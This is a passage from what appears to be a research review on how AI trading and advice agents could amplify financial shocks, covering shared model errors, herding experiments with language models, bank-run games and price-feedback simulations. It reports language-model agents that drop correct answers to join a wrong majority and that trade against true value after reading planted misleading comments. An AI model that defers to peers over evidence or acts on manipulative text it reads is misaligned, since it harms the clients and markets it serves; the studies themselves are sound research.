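A high score means that two models organise their text more differently than length and characters alone would suggest. Tieman and Markou then measured shared failures on ten benchmarks unrelated to the prompts. They counted how often both models gave the same wrong answer, among cases where at least one was wrong. They corrected for chance as CAPA does, but used the other 36 models to estimate how likely models are to choose each wrong answer. This deals with the main weakness of the earlier baselines.

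More diverse pairs of models shared fewer wrong answers. After controlling for capability and for how similar the answers were in meaning, the rank correlation averaged −0.216, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122. It was negative on all ten benchmarks, but the interval excluded zero on only four. The association is modest, equivalent to about 5% of the variation in ranks, and it shrank to −0.128 and −0.106 with better measures of meaning. The correlation held up better, at around −0.25 or stronger, with a version of the diversity score that removes each model's own typical level.

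When answers were decided by majority vote, the 200 most diverse of all 501,942 possible five-model teams gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable teams. They also gave slightly more right answers. Reducing wrong answers by about a tenth is useful for someone building a panel of models, but it would leave most of a population's shared error in place.

With capability held fixed, similarity of meaning alone predicted almost nothing about shared failures (−0.019). Yet the popular claim that models form a "hivemind" rests largely on such similarity. Researchers usually measure it by turning each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and comparing the lists. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) shows that this measure can easily mislead. Two answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as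 a river and time as a thief, typically score 0.70 to 0.72 on a scale where identical texts score 1.

### Discussion among copies

In the results so far, the models answered separately. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, let teams of up to 30 copies of one model see each other's answers and revise their own. On difficult arithmetic word problems, agreement between copies rose from 0.51 to 0.78 after discussion, on a scale from 0 to 1. The final answers of 30 copies were only as varied as those of 1.8 independent agents. On two multiple-choice tests, the equivalent was about 1.2 agents, though on one of these tests the copies already agreed almost completely before discussion.

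Much of the new agreement was on correct answers. Agents with wrong answers adopted a correct majority answer more readily than agents with right answers adopted a wrong one, and agents improved on average. But some agents did abandon right answers to join a wrong majority, so when the majority starts out wrong, discussion can spread the error and remove the dissent that might have exposed it.

In one control group, each agent saw only its own earlier answer, and in another, agents saw answers to unrelated questions. In both, accuracy rose about as much as it did with real discussion, and on the arithmetic problems 30 copies kept enough variety to have an effective size of about six agents. Of the changes that Bertalanič and Fortuna tried, only mixing different models raised the maximum effective size of a debating team. Most of their models were small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so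 the exact figures may not apply to the best current models.

### Why models resemble one another

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) lists three commonly suspected causes of similarity between models: developers train on much the same internet text, adjust their models towards answers that people prefer, and use similar architectures. The study found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. These correlations are less persuasive than they look, because the study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief.

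The evidence on later training is better. Goel and colleagues found that the link between capability and similar mistakes was stronger in models tuned to follow instructions. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) asked whether such tuning creates uniformity or only exposes what the model learned earlier. They taught a base model the format for writing metaphors, with no examples about the test topics. The model already favoured particular metaphors for most of these topics. When they added one example in which time is a sandwich, the model did not learn it, and 48% of its metaphors about time still used a river. The model needed five to seven repetitions to learn an implausible metaphor.

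The study concludes that tuning reveals and amplifies habits learned in the first stage of training but rarely introduces new ones. If so, changing only the last stage of training won't make models very different. But the study looks at metaphors and at how one model repeats itself, so it does not show that rival developers' models acquire the same habits.

A more ambitious explanation is that capable models all converge on the same internal picture of the world. Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, and Ross and colleagues mention it as a possible cause of their result. The original test used 1,024 captioned images and measured how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in an image model and a language model. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with up to 15 million items to choose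 from, and the overlap fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. With only 1,024 items, the two models had agreed mainly on broad categories. The original trend, in which better language models aligned more closely with image models, also levelled off for recent language models.

This is a serious problem for the claim that text and images lead to one shared representation, but it has less bearing on agents built on language models. When Koepke and colleagues compared models that work with the same kind of data, enlarging the set did not reduce their agreement. Two language models may well have similar internal representations even if neither resembles an image model.

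It is also unclear whether models are still becoming more alike. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared releases from five model families between 2024 and 2026. Each model's answers became more repetitive, but the differences between models grew on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly. Many of these measures concern vocabulary, layout or opening phrases, and models can become less alike in style while still making the same mistakes. By contrast, *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compared how models from different providers scored the same call transcripts, and found that newer models agreed more than their predecessors did. They already agreed closely on sentiment, but two models from September 2026 had a correlation of only 0.61 between their scores for how specific the language was.

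### From shared answers to shared actions

Almost all of this evidence comes from questions with fixed answers, while a deployed agent chooses a series of actions. Agents' actions can be more correlated than their judgements. If one advice agent estimates that a share is overpriced by 3% and another estimates 20%, both may still sell. Actions can also be less correlated than judgements, because agents on the same model may have different instructions, tools and clients.

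Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, compared models' actions directly. They measured how likely each of 100 open-weight models was to take the steps in a set of recorded tasks, and mapped the models so that similar ones were close together. They then ran the models as agents in a simulated household. Neighbours on the map took similar sequences of actions, even across model families and after controlling for size and success rate. In one task, a reference model and ten others all succeeded, so a test that records only success would miss the similarities and differences in their actions. Four of the reference model's five nearest neighbours on the map took the same short route, while three of the five models closest to it in size took longer ones.

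The similarity was weaker in some other environments. All 100 models also ran with the same surrounding software, unlike deployed agents, and similar actions are not necessarily shared errors. Ross and colleagues' panel is more relevant because it measures shared trading behaviour after removing the response to mispricing, but it covers seven models and hypothetical scenarios. None of these studies uses records from agents that competing firms run for real clients, so a supervisor would have to extrapolate from exam questions and simulations to estimate how strongly two firms' agents would correlate under stress.

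## Herding among AI agents

Similar models can lead agents to the same action even if no agent knows what the others are doing. Agents can also act alike because of one another. Suppose that a thousand agents withdraw their clients' money from the same investment fund on one morning. There are at least three possible explanations:

- The agents all read the same bad news about the fund and drew the same conclusion. Economists call this spurious herding, since nobody is following anybody.
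- Some agents saw others withdraw, inferred that those others knew something, and followed them despite having good information of their own about the fund. This is an informational cascade, and it is herding in the strict sense.
- Each agent expected the others to withdraw, and knew that whoever stays bears the cost of the fund's hurried asset sales. It left early to avoid that cost, even if it thought the fund was sound. This is a run.

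Two changes would distinguish a cascade, a run and a shared reaction to news. If the agents could not see one another's withdrawals, a cascade would never start, but agents reading the same news would still leave together. If agents lost nothing by staying while others left, they would have no reason to run, but a cascade could still form. A supervisor who has only the record of withdrawals can't make either change, and can't tell from that record which explanation is right.

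### How a cascade starts

Suppose an asset is worth either 100 or 0, with equal probability, and anyone can buy or sell it at a fixed price of 50. Traders act one at a time. Each has a private signal that is right 70% of the time, and sees what earlier traders did but not what their signals were.

1. The first trader gets a good signal, values the asset at 70 and buys.
2. The second trader also gets a good signal and can infer the first one from the purchase. The odds that the asset is worth 100 are now 0.7 × 0.7 to 0.3 × 0.3, or 49 to 9, so its expected value is about 84. The second trader buys.
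3. The third trader gets a bad signal. It cancels one of the two good signals, and the remaining one still makes the asset worth 70. That is above the price, so the third trader buys against their own signal.
4. The fourth trader knows that the third would have bought with either signal, and so learns nothing from that purchase. The fourth is in the same position as the third was, and buys too. So does everyone after that.

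No trader has made a mistake, but the whole crowd now relies on two signals. If traders follow their own signal when their information is evenly balanced, the crowd ends up on the wrong side with probability 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 16%. The pooled signals of a hundred traders would almost never be wrong.

A price that responds to trades can prevent this. If a dealer raises the price to 84 after the first two purchases, the third trader, who values the asset at 70, sells, and the sale reveals the bad signal. But cascades can still happen if the dealer moves the price too little, for example because he thinks most trades are noise.

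### Language models in a herding experiment

Cipriani and Guarino tested these predictions on 32 finance professionals in London in a study published in 2009. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, reran the study at the Federal Reserve with language models in place of the professionals. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro, and averaged the results. Each session had eight traders, who received the same 70% signals as in the example above. In every round, each trader stated what they would do with a good signal and with a bad one, so the researchers could see directly when the signal made no difference.

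In Treatment I, the dealer knows that every trader has information and adjusts the price fully, so traders always do best by following their own signals. In Treatment II, the dealer assumes that only about 14% of trades carry information, so the price moves slowly and herding is sometimes profitable.

| Share of decisions (%) | People, Treatment I | Models, Treatment I | People, Treatment II | Models, Treatment II |
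| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followed the signal in both cases | 45.7 | 61.0 | 50.9 | 97.4 |
| Followed one signal, no trade on the other | 19.6 | 29.5 | 20.1 | 2.6 |
| Same trade whatever the signal | 19.0 | 9.4 | 12.0 | 0 |
| No trade whatever the signal | 12.3 | 0.1 | 16.5 | 0 |
| Traded against both signals | 3.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Treatment III fixed the price at 50, as in the worked example. The models followed their signals in more than 99% of decisions, although herding would have been profitable in 38% of them.

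The third row of the table overstates how much the professionals herded, because it also includes trades against the crowd. Hansen and Lee's 2026 update of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* separates the two. In Treatment I, the professionals went with the crowd in 4.9% of decisions and against it in 8.9%, and in the rest there was no majority to follow. In Treatment II, they herded in 6.2% of decisions, and did so in only about one in ten of the cases where it would have been profitable. The models never herded in either treatment. The professionals therefore herded only five or six percentage points more often than the models.

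The models seem to trade independently largely because they fail to account for earlier trades. In one round of Treatment II, earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price stood at 62. Using its signal alone, Claude 3.7 valued the asset at 70 with a good signal and 30 with a bad one, so it planned to buy on the first and sell on the second. Given the earlier trades, the asset was worth 96 with a good signal and 83 with a bad one, so buying was right in both cases. Hansen and Lee found the same signal-only calculation in about 63% of the models' written explanations.

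The models' failure to use the trading history also explains their contrarian trades in Treatment I. After four sales in a row had pushed the price down to 15.52, two agents chose to buy even on a bad signal, because they still valued the asset at 30. Ignoring what other agents do prevents herding, but it also prevents learning from them. A more capable model that used the trading history might well herd more.

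Hansen and Lee also report that guidance on maximising profit could induce the models to herd. Whenever herding paid, the prompt told the agent that following the herd was optimal and whether that meant buying or selling. The models herded in 47% of Treatment II decisions, though herding paid in 82%, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15.0 units of the experimental currency. Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 each herded in 75% of decisions, and Nova Pro never did. A prompt that only cast the agent as a professional trader trained to maximise profits changed little. The experiment therefore shows that most of these models will herd when told to, which matters if firms write such instructions, but not that pursuing profit leads them to herd.

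One variation produced a shared error instead. Hansen and Lee changed the good signal from white to red and the bad signal from blue to green, and explained this in the instructions. Claude 3.5 got every decision backwards. Llama 3 began to herd in some rounds, while Claude 3.7 behaved much as before.

### Withdrawing before the others do

Runs need a different experiment, in which an agent's payoff depends on what the others do. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper (no. 3225), used a fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom may withdraw early. An investor who withdraws gets 1. One who stays gets

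2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

where θ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the fund's investments and W is the number of others who withdraw. The 1.25 is there because the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 to raise 1 in cash. If θ is 0.6, staying pays 1.2 when nobody leaves, exactly 1 when 20 others leave, and 0.79 when all 29 others do. Whether to stay then depends on what one expects of the others. Below a θ of 0.5 it is always better to leave, and above roughly 0.77 it is always better to stay.

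Anand and colleagues first gave the decision to simple Q-learning agents, which start with no information about the game. Each agent keeps a score for each action and, after each round, moves the score of the action it took a tenth of the way towards the payoff. It also tries actions at random, less and less often, over 500,000 rounds. When returns were certain, these agents learned to coordinate, all leaving when θ was below about 0.56 and all staying when it was higher.

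The learning agents did much worse when the fund could default. In this version, the fund returns 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise. The average return is unchanged, so a risk-neutral investor should behave as before. But the agents withdrew far too often, even when staying was better regardless of what the others did.

The cause is known as the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. Suppose θ is 0.8 and nobody leaves, so that staying is worth 1.6 on average. Each default cuts an agent's score for staying by a tenth, and five in a row reduce it from 1.6 to 0.94, below the certain 1 from leaving. The agent then stays only in its increasingly rare random trials, so it has little chance to find out that the score is too low. A default hits every agent that stayed, so their scores for staying fall together, and each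 agent that leaves reduces the payoff for the rest. When the fund paid 0.75 in a default instead of nothing, with the same average return, agents no longer withdrew where staying was clearly best. Anand and colleagues expect the bias to return even then if training runs long enough.

The learning agents make these withdrawals because they have all learned to do so from the same bad experiences. They have no beliefs about one another, but a supervisor would probably mistake the withdrawals for a run.

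The language-model agents were 30 copies of DeepSeek R1-0528, a reasoning model from May 2025, all with the same prompt and with randomness set to the minimum. Default risk hardly affected them, because they calculated the average return. They also worked out almost exactly how many withdrawals would make staying a mistake, but they disagreed on how many to expect. For middling values of θ, some copies stayed because they expected everyone to choose the outcome that was best for the group. Others withdrew because they expected everyone to play safe, treated the rest as equally likely to stay or withdraw, or prepared for the worst. This split made the total number of withdrawals hard to predict. Agents that share a model can therefore act differently when a problem has several defensible answers.

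The disagreement disappeared when each copy received its own slightly inaccurate reading of θ. All 30 reasoned that the others would withdraw below some cutoff. With a true θ of 0.55, 16 withdrew and 14 stayed because their readings differed. Private readings made the population more predictable but not necessarily safer. The theoretical cutoff is about 0.57, although the fund is worth keeping at anything above 0.5. When θ is between those values, agents that reason correctly about one another withdraw from a fund that would have paid them more if they had all stayed.

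### Markets of models and markets of people

Two other groups compared whole markets. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) used a design known for producing bubbles among people in *LLM Trading*. Traders buy and sell a share over 30 periods. The share pays an average dividend of 0.7 and cash earns 5% interest, so the share is worth 0.7/0.05, or 14, throughout. They ran 19 markets with people and three markets for each of six models, with 20 copies of the model in each market.

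Human traders produced large bubbles, with an average price typically about 21 away from the share's true value of 14. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was typically off by 0.7 and GPT-4o by 0.9. The other four models priced the share less accurately. GPT-3.5 was off by about 5, Grok-2 produced a recognisable bubble and crash, Mistral Large produced a smaller one, and Gemini 1.5 Pro priced the share too low before correcting. Mixing all six models did not reliably prevent bubbles, since one of the three mixed markets had one. The models varied less in their trading strategies than people did.

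*Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) reports a less reassuring result with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Groups of six agents spent 50 periods forecasting a price that depended mainly on their own average forecast. When higher forecasts raised the price, as in a speculative market, people followed trends, typically adding about 67% of the latest price change to their forecasts. GPT-4 followed trends about as strongly as people did, and GPT-3.5 did so more strongly. Prices in GPT-3.5's markets had bubble-like swings that took much longer to reverse than those in people's markets. When higher forecasts lowered the price, neither people nor models followed trends much. The models' forecasting rules were again more alike than people's.

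The difference between the two results may come from what the agents could calculate. Henning and colleagues' traders could work out the share's value with one division, and the better models did so. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' forecasters had to predict a price that the other forecasters largely determined, and past prices were their main guide. Investors in real markets have plenty of information about value but no simple way to calculate it, so good behaviour in the first setting may not carry over to those markets.

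Neither experiment measures cascades, because the forecasters saw only prices, not one another's forecasts, and had no private signals to ignore. Following a trend can still drive prices away from value through price feedback, which the next section covers.

### Agents that defer to their peers

In the basic version of Nagaraj and Lee's model of a fleet, agents share a shock but do not react to one another. (This is the same Lee who ran the herding experiment.) An extended version adds to each agent's harm a fraction λ of the average harm that the other agents do. The fraction measures deference to peers. If the agents would do an average harm of 1 without it and λ is 0.5, their responses add 0.5, the responses to those responses add 0.25, and so on, up to a total of 2. In general, deference multiplies the average harm by

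1 / (1 − λ)

which economists call a social multiplier. With the numbers from the basic model, a λ of 0.6 multiplies the floor on expected shortfall by 2.5, from 0.75 to 1.875.

Constant deference only amplifies an existing risk. Without the common shock, a large fleet with a λ of 0.6 does an average harm of 0.375 instead of 0.15 every day, with no especially bad days.

That changes if agents defer more under stress. Nagaraj and Lee suppose that there is no shared model and no common shock, and that each agent's own harm still averages 0.15. Deference, λ, is 0.1 on 97% of days and rises to 0.6 on the 3% of days with stress. The average harm is 0.167 on a normal day and 0.375 on a stressed one. Expected shortfall, the average harm over the worst 5% of days, is 0.292, compared with an average of 0.173 over all days. Adding agents does not lower the expected shortfall. The agents' harms rise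 together even though each agent may run on a different model.

Giving every agent a different model would therefore not reduce herding through this channel. Dividing the agents into groups that respond only to their own members would help, but only if each group comes under stress independently. In that case, using 16 groups reduces the excess over the average from about 0.12 to 0.023. In a market-wide panic, all the groups would be under stress at once, so dividing them would help little.

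This argument depends on the assumption that deference rises under stress, which Nagaraj and Lee call a conjecture that no experiment has tested. They suggest repeating the herding experiment with less time to decide, worse or conflicting signals, or a higher penalty for being wrong alone. They read the original results as evidence that λ is low for agents without special instructions. That is plausible, but the experiment measured how often agents ignored their signals, not λ itself.

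### Whether AI agents herd more than people

Most of this evidence goes against the common claim that AI agents herd, in the strict sense, more than people do. The main exception is the experiment in which teams of identical models discussed their answers, and some agents gave up a right answer to join a wrong majority. Those agents could read one another's answers, while Hansen and Lee's agents saw only trades. Agents that exchange messages may therefore be more prone to copying than agents that watch a market, though nobody ran the discussion experiment with people for comparison.

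People who warn about AI herding often mean only that agents will act alike, and the experiment provides much less evidence about that. Hansen and Lee suggest that agents' reliance on private information could make market reactions more varied, but they drew each trader's signal separately. If eight traders follow independent signals that are each right 70% of the time, all eight are wrong about once in 15,000 cases. If they follow one shared signal, all eight are wrong in 30% of cases. Advice agents that put the same news report through the same model are close to the second situation, and ignoring what other traders do does not make their errors independent.

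The models in these experiments are also old. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the spring of 2024, the other market and herding experiments used models released no later than February 2025, and even DeepSeek R1-0528 is a year and a half old. Newer models may make fewer elementary errors, as Claude 3.7 did with the reversed colours. They may also infer better what other traders know, but the cascade example shows that even traders who do this perfectly sometimes follow one another in the wrong direction.

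## How simultaneous reactions deepen a shock

Agents that ignore one another can still affect one another through prices. As with the banks that had to keep their holdings under a cap, one holder's sales lower the price, and the lower price can force the others to sell. This can happen even if the agents do not herd or run on the same model, as long as their rules react to the same price.

### Going round the loop

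One common rule is a volatility target. The agent estimates how much the client's portfolio moves on a typical day and, if the estimate exceeds the client's limit, cuts the client's shares in proportion. In Saurabh Kohli's simulated market, the estimate comes from a weighted average of past squared returns, in which the latest day counts for 6%. Suppose a portfolio normally moves 1.2% a day, exactly the client's limit, and then loses 4% in one day.

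1. The average squared return rises from 1.44 to 0.94 × 1.44 + 0.06 × 16, or about 2.31. The estimated daily movement is the square root of that, 1.52%.
2. The limit of 1.2% is now only 79% of the estimate, so the agent sells about 21% of the client's shares.
3. Every other agent with the same rule makes the same calculation from the same prices and sells at the same time, which lowers prices further.
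4. The new fall enters the estimate. If it is 2%, the estimated movement rises to 1.55%, and the agents have to sell a little more.

The loop gain, κ, measures how strongly this process feeds itself. It is the size of the further move that the agents' reaction causes, as a fraction of the first move. If κ is 0.5, a 2% fall leads to sales that lower prices by another 1%. The 1% fall leads to one of 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on. The total is

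2% × (1 + κ + κ² + κ³ + …) = 2% / (1 − κ)

The 2% fall becomes 4% at κ = 0.5 and 10% at κ = 0.8. The multiplier 1/(1 − κ) has the same form as the social multiplier for agents that defer to their peers, although here the agents respond only to prices.

The multiplier grows quickly as κ approaches 1. Raising κ from 0.1 to 0.2 adds about 0.3 percentage points to the final fall, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 10. If κ is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the selling continues until something outside the loop stops it. With a higher κ, the fall also takes more rounds. The first four moves make up 94% of the total fall at κ = 0.5 but only 59% at κ = 0.8. If each round takes a month, other investors have time to notice that shares are cheap and buy them, but few will do so if each round takes a minute.

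In Kohli's formula, κ depends on how much of the market the agents manage, how many of them follow the rule, how much the rule makes them sell and how far their sales move prices. Take a rule that keeps a client's shares at three times the "cushion", the amount by which the client's wealth exceeds a guaranteed floor. A client with wealth of 100 and a floor of 80 has a cushion of 20 and holds 60 in shares. If shares lose 10%, the holding is worth 54, wealth is 94 and the cushion is 14. The rule now allows only 42 in shares, so the agent sells 12. (The holding shrinks by 18 in all, but the lower price accounts for 6 of that, and counting it as selling would overstate the gain.)

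If agents manage 5% of the market and half of them follow this rule, they sell 0.3% of the market. If selling 1% of the market lowers prices by 5%, the first fall of 10% leads to another of 1.5%, so κ is 0.15. With the other numbers unchanged, κ would reach 1 if agents managed a third of the market.

The values 0.5 and 0.8 are only illustrations. In Kohli's full simulation, the estimated gain reached just 0.06, which turns a 2% fall into a 2.13% fall. This was in a version where agents managed up to 20% of the market, all had automatic risk rules, and price impact was proportional to selling. The estimate averages over calm and turbulent days, so the gain may well be higher in a crisis. Still, it suggests that most of the damage in this simulation comes from the agents' simultaneous first reaction to a shock, before the loop repeats many times.

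### Why a cascade may stop by itself

The multiplier assumes that twice as much selling moves the price twice as far. Studies of large orders in real markets find that the price instead moves roughly with the square root of the amount sold. One explanation is that many potential buyers are waiting for lower prices. If the density of their orders grows in proportion to the distance below the current price, the total number of orders down to a distance x grows with x², so selling four times as much moves the price only twice as far.

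Kohli's market follows this square-root law. Each further sale moves the price less than the one before, so the loop gain falls as unabsorbed selling accumulates. Suppose κ starts at 1.6, which would cause an endless cascade under the simple formula. It falls to 0.8 when the unabsorbed selling has grown fourfold, and to 0.4 when it has grown sixteenfold. Each round is then less than half as large as the last, and the cascade dies out.

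Higher volatility counteracts the fall in κ. In the model, doubling measured volatility doubles how far a given amount of selling moves the price. If volatility doubles while unabsorbed selling quadruples, κ does not fall.

Kohli also built two limits into the simulation. Agents cannot trade more than one day's normal volume in any share, and a trading halt stops them from pushing the market down further once it has fallen 7% in a day. The absence of runaway cascades is therefore partly a result of these limits. The square-root law is also less certain to hold in a panic, when the waiting buyers may cancel their orders.

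### Three precedents

Portfolio insurers in the 1980s promised clients a minimum portfolio value and sold shares as prices fell, much like the agents with the cushion rule. According to the estimates Kohli cites, investors had $60–90 billion under such formulas in October 1987, only 2–3% of a US stock market worth roughly $3 trillion. The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by 22.6% on 19 October, and selling under these formulas may have contributed to the fall.

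Like portfolio insurers, advice agents with automatic risk rules would sell mechanically for many clients who each had good reason to want protection. But in 1987 a few institutions did a large share of the selling, so an authority could in principle have called them. Agents would spread the same selling over millions of small accounts at many firms.

In August 2007, losses hit hedge funds that used statistical models to buy shares that looked cheap and bet against those that looked expensive. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo (who also co-wrote the study of AI traders with Ross) reconstructed a simple strategy of this kind. Without borrowed money, it lost nearly 7% from 7 to 9 August and regained almost 6% on the 10th. Many funds had borrowed to invest, which multiplied their losses. Khandani and Lo thought one or more large funds had probably closed their positions in a hurry,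 which hurt every fund with similar positions and pushed some of them to sell as well. The S&P 500 index nevertheless ended the week slightly higher than it began.

This is probably the closest precedent for agents that share a model. The funds had reached similar positions by applying similar methods to the same data, and the damage was in particular shares rather than the market as a whole. The main difference is that most savers, unlike the funds, do not borrow to invest, so no lender will force their agents to sell after a loss, though a risk rule still can.

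The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value. Ross and colleagues cite it as a case of algorithms with similar heuristics failing together, but US regulators' report gave a large role to a single seller. A fund was using a program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures at a pace that depended on trading volume but not on price. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Many buyers then withdrew and prices collapsed, though they recovered most of the loss within half an hour.

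The 2010 program reacted to volume, so testing how it responded to falling prices would have missed the problem. AI agents may also react to things nobody has thought to test. They are slower than high-frequency traders, since a language model usually needs seconds or longer to reach a decision, but they would still act before most supervisors could. Unlike the 2010 program, they can consider whether a price makes sense, though whether this helps depends on what they have been reading.

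### Language models in a simulated market

Agents that know what an asset is worth can make a shock smaller by buying whenever the price drops below that value. Their buying pushes the price back up, so κ is negative. At κ = −0.5, a 2% fall shrinks to 1.33%.

Ross and colleagues tested real language models in a market with one asset and 100 rounds. The asset's true value started at 100, rose to 120 in round 33 and dropped to 90 in round 66. The AI agents saw recent prices, their own cash and holdings, and a noisy signal of the true value. The other participants were a market maker, who quoted prices, and noise traders, who bought and sold at random. Ross and colleagues replaced more and more of the noise traders with agents running on the same model and measured tracking error, the average gap between the price and the true value.

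With accurate signals, tracking error fell steadily as the share of AI agents rose. Once the agents had replaced all the noise traders, it averaged about 1.3 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet scores highest of the three on general benchmarks, but it placed the smallest orders for a given mispricing and so corrected the price least.

In a second experiment, every agent also read eight comments about the market in each round. When the comments were generic and pointed in different directions, AI agents still brought the price closer to the true value than noise traders did. When all eight claimed that the signal overstated the value by 25–30%, tracking error rose with the share of AI agents. With no noise traders in the market, the error was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone.

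Suppose the true value has just risen to 120 and the price is still near 100. An agent that believes the false comments lowers its estimate from 120 to between 92 and 96, decides the asset is overpriced and sells when it should buy. With the generic comments, 100% of orders from Gemini 2.0 Flash, Haiku and Sonnet moved the price in the right direction. With the false comments, the share was only 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet.

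The experiment shows that the same models can either stabilise or destabilise a market, depending on what they read. It is weaker evidence of how often they would destabilise one. The comments told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the result partly measures how readily they follow instructions. Every agent read the comments in every round, and the market had no better-informed traders who could profit by betting against the crowd. The market also had only one asset, so the experiment could not show effects on other assets. Ross and colleagues used only three random seeds per condition in this experiment and five in the first. Two of the three models in each experiment were small and cheap, and a stronger model might be less likely to trust the comments. But Sonnet, the most capable model tested, had the worst record on direction.

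### Adoption and speed

The agents in Kohli's simulation follow fixed rules rather than using language models, and their random views are correlated about as much as those of real models. But the simulation has 20 shares, whose returns come from 33 years of US data, and it includes the risk rules that Ross and colleagues left out. Half the agents have a volatility target, and 30% have a drawdown rule that halves a client's shareholdings after a 15% loss and restores them when half of that loss is recovered. Clients also consult their agents more when markets are turbulent. On a flat day 10% do so, compared with 55% after a move three times the normal size.

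Kohli measured how far the agents themselves pushed the market down over five days, and reported the loss exceeded in only the worst 1% of cases. This tail loss was 62 basis points (0.62%) when agents managed 1% of the market, 141 at 5% and 216 at 15%. A fifteenfold increase in adoption multiplied the loss by about 3.5, close to what the square-root law implies. When Kohli made price impact proportional to selling and gave every agent risk rules, the tail loss was 308 basis points at 5% adoption and 1,052 at 20%. The estimates therefore depend heavily on assumptions. They also vary between runs, since Kohli's baseline case gave 195 basis points in another set of simulations.

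He then gave the same views and risk rules to an older kind of automated adviser, which reviews each client every 21 trading days on staggered dates, so it checks only about 5% of clients on any one day. Tail losses with AI agents were 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as with the older adviser, depending on adoption. At 5% adoption the ratio was 1.82, with a margin of ±0.79, so the true effect could be small or much larger. The AI agents check risk daily, trade immediately and respond to clients' attention, and the comparison does not separate the effects of these differences.

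These losses barely showed up in ordinary volatility. Annual volatility was 19.5% without agents and 19.7% when agents managed 15% of the market. Extreme daily returns did not become more common either. A supervisor who watched only these statistics would probably conclude that the agents were harmless.

Kohli also replayed the actual returns from seven downturns and added agents that managed 10% of the market.

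| Downturn | Fall without agents | Change in the fall due to agents (basis points) | Largest decline caused by agents at any point (basis points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1998 hedge fund crisis | 25.3% | +253 | 561 |
| 2000–01 dot-com crash | 26.3% | +109 | 351 |
| 2008 financial crisis | 67.8% | −148 | 604 |
| 2011 euro crisis | 18.8% | +178 | 343 |
| 2018 volatility shocks | 23.2% | +88 | 312 |
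| 2020 pandemic crash | 39.7% | +858 | 939 |
| 2022 bear market | 17.8% | −15 | 213 |

The agents did the most harm in 2020, when they deepened the market's fall from 39.7% to about 48%. Volatility jumped, their rules made them sell, and the market hit bottom before they could buy back. The 2008 crisis was slower. Agents still pushed prices down by about 6% at one point, but they sold early and bought again as volatility eased, before the market bottomed. The trough was slightly shallower than without them. The changes for 2018 and 2022 are within the margin of error.

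The replays treat actual returns as independent of automated selling. But by one estimate that Kohli cites, investors already had up to $2 trillion in strategies that manage volatility, and the 2020 figures presumably include the effect of some of their selling. The 858 basis points would be in addition to that effect.

### Why risk rules matter more than shared views

Kohli's central finding is that automatic risk rules, not shared views, drive the market-wide selling. The agents' views in his simulation are mostly about which shares are better than others. An agent that comes to prefer one share sells others to buy it, so even a million agents with identical views sell little on balance. A volatility rule makes agents reduce every holding at once, and because they all measure volatility from the same prices, they do so together whichever provider's model they use.

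To test this, Kohli varied the agents' views from fully independent to those of a single provider. Tail losses did not rise. When agents traded more aggressively on their views, losses were lower with one provider (144 basis points) than with independent views (205).

This odd result comes from the square-root law. Suppose risk rules make agents sell 4 units of each of two shares. Each price falls by √4, or 2. Now suppose the agents also share a preference for the first share, which makes them buy 5 units of it and sell 5 more of the second. The first share has net buying of 1 and rises by 1, while the second has net selling of 9 and falls by 3. The average fall is now 1 instead of 2, although total net selling is still 8 units. If impact were proportional to selling, the average fall would be 4 in both cases. When Kohli reran the simulation with proportional impact, most of the apparent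 benefit of concentration disappeared, though the margins of error overlap.

The second share does worse because of the shared preference, as in August 2007. In the simulation, when the agents traded more aggressively on their views, their effect on single shares on the worst days rose from 390 to 485 basis points, while the market-wide tail loss hardly changed.

How far the finding applies to real agents depends on whether their views are about individual companies or the whole market. When Kohli made every agent pessimistic for five days, the market fell by about 1.2%. After a bank fails or a war breaks out, language models might well agree that all shares will fall, and that shared view could cause market-wide selling even without a risk rule. The finding is more convincing for ordinary days, when opinions differ mainly about individual companies.

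These rules don't require AI, and investment funds have used them for years. AI agents could matter because they would apply such rules every day for many more savers.

### Deposits that move by themselves

A bank run is a similar loop. Withdrawals force the bank to sell assets at a loss, which gives the remaining customers a reason to leave. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in a speech in Milan on 16 November, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026), that AI agents could speed this up. According to EconoTimes' summary, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), agents might notice that another bank pays more interest, or that their customer's bank is in difficulty, and transfer the money on their own. Banks and regulators would then have less time to react.

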